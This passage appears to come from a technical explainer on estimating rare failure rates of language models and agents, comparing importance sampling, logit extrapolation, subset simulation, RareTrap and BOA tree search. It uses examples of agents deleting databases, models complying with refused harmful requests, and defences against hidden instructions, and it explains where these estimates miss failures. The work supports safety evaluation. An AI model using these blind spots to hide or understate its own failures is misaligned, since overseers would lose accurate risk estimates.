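| Rate of the event | Direct samples | Samples after training | Reduction in total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
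| 2.6 per 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017× (a large loss) |
| 1 per 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42× (a loss) |
| 3 per 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| 5.8 per million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6× |
| 1.3 per million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

The number of direct samples needed is about 3 divided by the event's rate (the rule of three), because a smaller sample would too often contain no event. The break-even point here is about one in 30,000, but it would probably differ for agents, whose runs cost far more. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest saving was only 11-fold. The more ways an event can happen, the harder it is to cover, and a real catastrophe can happen in a great many ways.

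Yang and colleagues also warn against relying on the effective sample size, a standard check on how uneven the weights are. It uses only the weights in the sample, so it can look excellent even when the proposal has missed one of the ways the event can happen. In the database example, this happens in 95% of tests.

### Blending two versions of a model

Logit path extrapolation combines amplification with a fitted line. The evaluator takes a second model that shows the behaviour more often and blends the two models' scores for each next token in varying proportions. The evaluator then measures the rate of the behaviour at blends where it is common, plots the logarithm of the rate against the original model's share of the blend, and extends a straight line to 100%. If the rate is 10% at a 40% share, 1% at 50% and 0.1% at 60%, the estimated rate for the original model is one in ten million.

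One test of this method used Qwen 3 4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. The task was to identify, among harmful requests the model had refused 100 times, those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. The method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling and also outperformed importance sampling. Success at this task shows that the method can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. Unlike a generalized Pareto tail, the straight line is an observed pattern that no theorem justifies.

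A more serious objection is that the second model may misbehave in different ways from the original. If it only deletes databases, adding more of it to the blend makes deletion more common but not overwriting. The line then gives the original model's rate of deletion, 2 per 100,000 in the earlier example, and misses the other 8. Importance sampling would correct this with enough runs, but more runs at the same blends would only make the wrong line more precise.

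Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested how much this matters using versions of Qwen3-8B further trained to write secure code. One failure was comparing two secret tokens with a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Their method exaggerates the difference between the model before and after training until failures become common, then has a judge label a single batch of 1,024 runs. The batch gives a failure rate, and the probabilities of the failing answers give the slope, which is how quickly failures become rarer as the exaggeration is reduced back to the real model.

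Of 41 estimates made by extending this slope, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, at rates down to a few in 100,000. The same batch also gives an importance sampling estimate, so the two methods can be compared directly. The table shows five of the harder cases, in which the model wrote whole functions. Coverage is the share of the real model's failures in which the failing program also appeared in the amplified batch.

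| Coding task and training step | Directly counted rate | Coverage | Extended slope ÷ direct rate | Importance sampling ÷ direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 329, step 10 | 12 per 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Task 502, step 8 | 10 per 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Task 502, step 9 | 8 per 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Task 329, step 7 | 390 per 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Task 400, step 10 | 19 per 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

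With low coverage, importance sampling was up to 77 times too low and once 11 times too high, as in the database example. With high coverage, it was more accurate than the slope. The direct counts contain only 5 to 29 failures each, so small differences from 1 mean little. Calculating coverage requires the direct count that importance sampling is meant to replace, but an evaluator can still compare the importance sampling and slope estimates. A large gap between them, as in the first two rows, is a clear warning, but a small gap is weaker reassurance, because both estimates were far too low in the third row. The slope's success in the first row may not be typical, because failures missing from the batch need not become rarer at the same pace as those in it.

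### Reaching the event in stages

Subset simulation divides the path to a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities, without needing a second model. The evaluator scores 1,000 runs, keeps the worst 100, and uses the mildest score among them as the first cut-off. The evaluator then makes small random changes to the inputs of those 100 to produce new runs, and accepts only those at least as bad as the cut-off. The worst tenth of this new group sets the next cut-off, and the process repeats. If the catastrophe level is at the third cut-off, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

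With 900 new runs per stage, this takes 2,800 runs in all. Direct sampling would find about three catastrophes in that many runs, so the method offers little advantage here. But six stages reach one in a million with 5,500 runs, and that many direct runs would almost certainly contain no catastrophes. The method reaches the event itself and does not assume a curve, as a fitted tail does. Both need a graded score that rises on the way to the catastrophe, so this method would probably also miss sudden failures such as the delete command with the empty variable.

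*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies this in a program called RareTrap, which measures how often a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself almost endlessly. RareTrap needs only prompts and answers, so it also works on closed commercial models. At their higher effort settings, GPT-5.4 produced over-long output for an estimated 1.3% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for about 0.034%.

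These rates hold only for RareTrap's artificial prompts. A formula turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a chosen language model, and the strings need not form sensible sentences. The choice of that model can change the measured rate by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the rate of over-long answers was 54.5% with its own vocabulary and 0.93% with that of a small Qwen model. The paper describes its figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. It checked their accuracy in only four settings, at rates high enough to measure by direct sampling.

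Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same idea inside small models like those of Wu and Hilton. They varied the model's internal activations, rather than its prompts, in stages, partly because searches over inputs often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized similarly, their method beat the strongest alternative on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. Many developers would accept some false alarms about a catastrophe to avoid being told that a dangerous agent is safe.

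Parulekar and Liu also found a problem with the earlier comparisons. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates, which removed any estimates of zero. A developer with an untested agent doesn't know the true rates, so can't make this adjustment.

### Searching an agent's possible actions

Lin and colleagues argue that evaluators should search through an agent's possible actions instead of just sampling its behavior. Their program, BOA, treats an episode as a tree. Each branch is a possible continuation by the model, and tool results connect one turn to the next. BOA first explores widely, then concentrates on the branches that a judge model rates as most dangerous.

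The safety score ignores any sequence whose probability is less than a chosen fraction of that of a typical sequence of the same length. It is the probability of the safe sequences above this floor divided by the probability of all sequences above it. If all the sequences above the floor have a total probability of 5% and the safe ones have a total probability of 4%, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 would mean that every sequence above the floor is safe, but it would not cover the other 95% of the probability. This omission matters for long texts, where each sequence is very unlikely but there are an enormous number of them.

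The researchers ran four open models on 72 tasks from an agent-safety benchmark. BOA found unsafe action sequences on tasks where the usual single run with greedy decoding had looked safe. On tasks that all four models had passed in that single run, Llama-3.1-70B had an average safety score of 0.88. The researchers describe the score as the share of explored sequences that the judge labelled safe. Because BOA deliberately explores dangerous branches, a score of 0.88 does not mean that 12% of the model's real runs would be unsafe. The scores are more useful for comparisons. For example, one general-purpose defence against hidden instructions lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.396 to 0.327, while a defence written for those attacks raised it to 0.825.

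The average search took 122 to 358 seconds per task on powerful graphics processors, with a limit of ten minutes. The largest model generated about 1,100 tokens per task. The smallest generated about 93,000 because it made invalid tool calls and had to retry many times. At that speed, all 72 tasks take about two and a half to seven hours per model. The paper does not compare BOA with spending the same computing time on ordinary random runs, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the search and how much from looking at more sequences. BOA may be most useful for the unsafe sequences it finds, which engineers can read and use to fix the agent.

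### Why long episodes are difficult

Of these methods, only BOA has been through tests on multi-step agents.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with altered models | Model weights | Single answers to requests |
| Iterative unalignment | Model weights and a signal that rises with the event | Texts of up to 50 tokens |
| Logit path extrapolation and ALE | Token probabilities from two versions of a model | Single answers and short pieces of code |
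| RareTrap | Prompts, answers and a graded score | Single answers to artificial prompts |
| BOA | Token probabilities and an environment that can replay tool calls | Agent tasks with several turns |

In theory, importance sampling extends easily to agents. The weight of an episode is the product of P/Q over every token the model writes. If the tools respond the same way to both models, the probabilities of their responses cancel, so the evaluator does not need to know them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives such a formula for multi-turn conversations but does not test it.

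The difficulty comes from multiplying so many ratios. Because the average weight is 1, the effective sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by the average squared weight, known as the second moment. Suppose that at each step the agent chooses between two harmless options with equal probability, and the proposal shifts this to 55% and 45%. The second moment for one step is 0.5²/0.55 + 0.5²/0.45, or about 1.01. After 50 independent steps, it is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6, which is tolerable. After 1,000 steps, it is about 21,000, so 21,000 runs give an effective sample size of about one. Many agent episodes are far longer than 1,000 tokens, and if each token is a step, the second moment at 10,000 tokens is about 10⁴³.

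A proposal that differs from the agent at only a few steps avoids most of this. If it changes 20 steps, the second moment is 1.01²⁰, or 1.22, however long the episode is. This is why it works to let an altered model write only the beginning of an answer. For an agent, the evaluator would want to intervene at the few decisions that lead to danger, such as whether to retry after a permission error. The evaluator would have to know in advance which decisions those are.

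Subset simulation needs no such weights, so it avoids this problem with long episodes. If a sandbox can save and restore its state, an evaluator could stop 1,000 episodes when they first come close to a dangerous action, then restart each of the closest 100 several times from its saved state. The evaluator would multiply the probabilities of the stages to estimate the probability of the dangerous action. None of these studies tried this with a language-model agent. The method would work only for dangers that build up gradually. The restarted episodes would also share their early steps, so 1,000 of them would provide less information than 1,000 separate ones.
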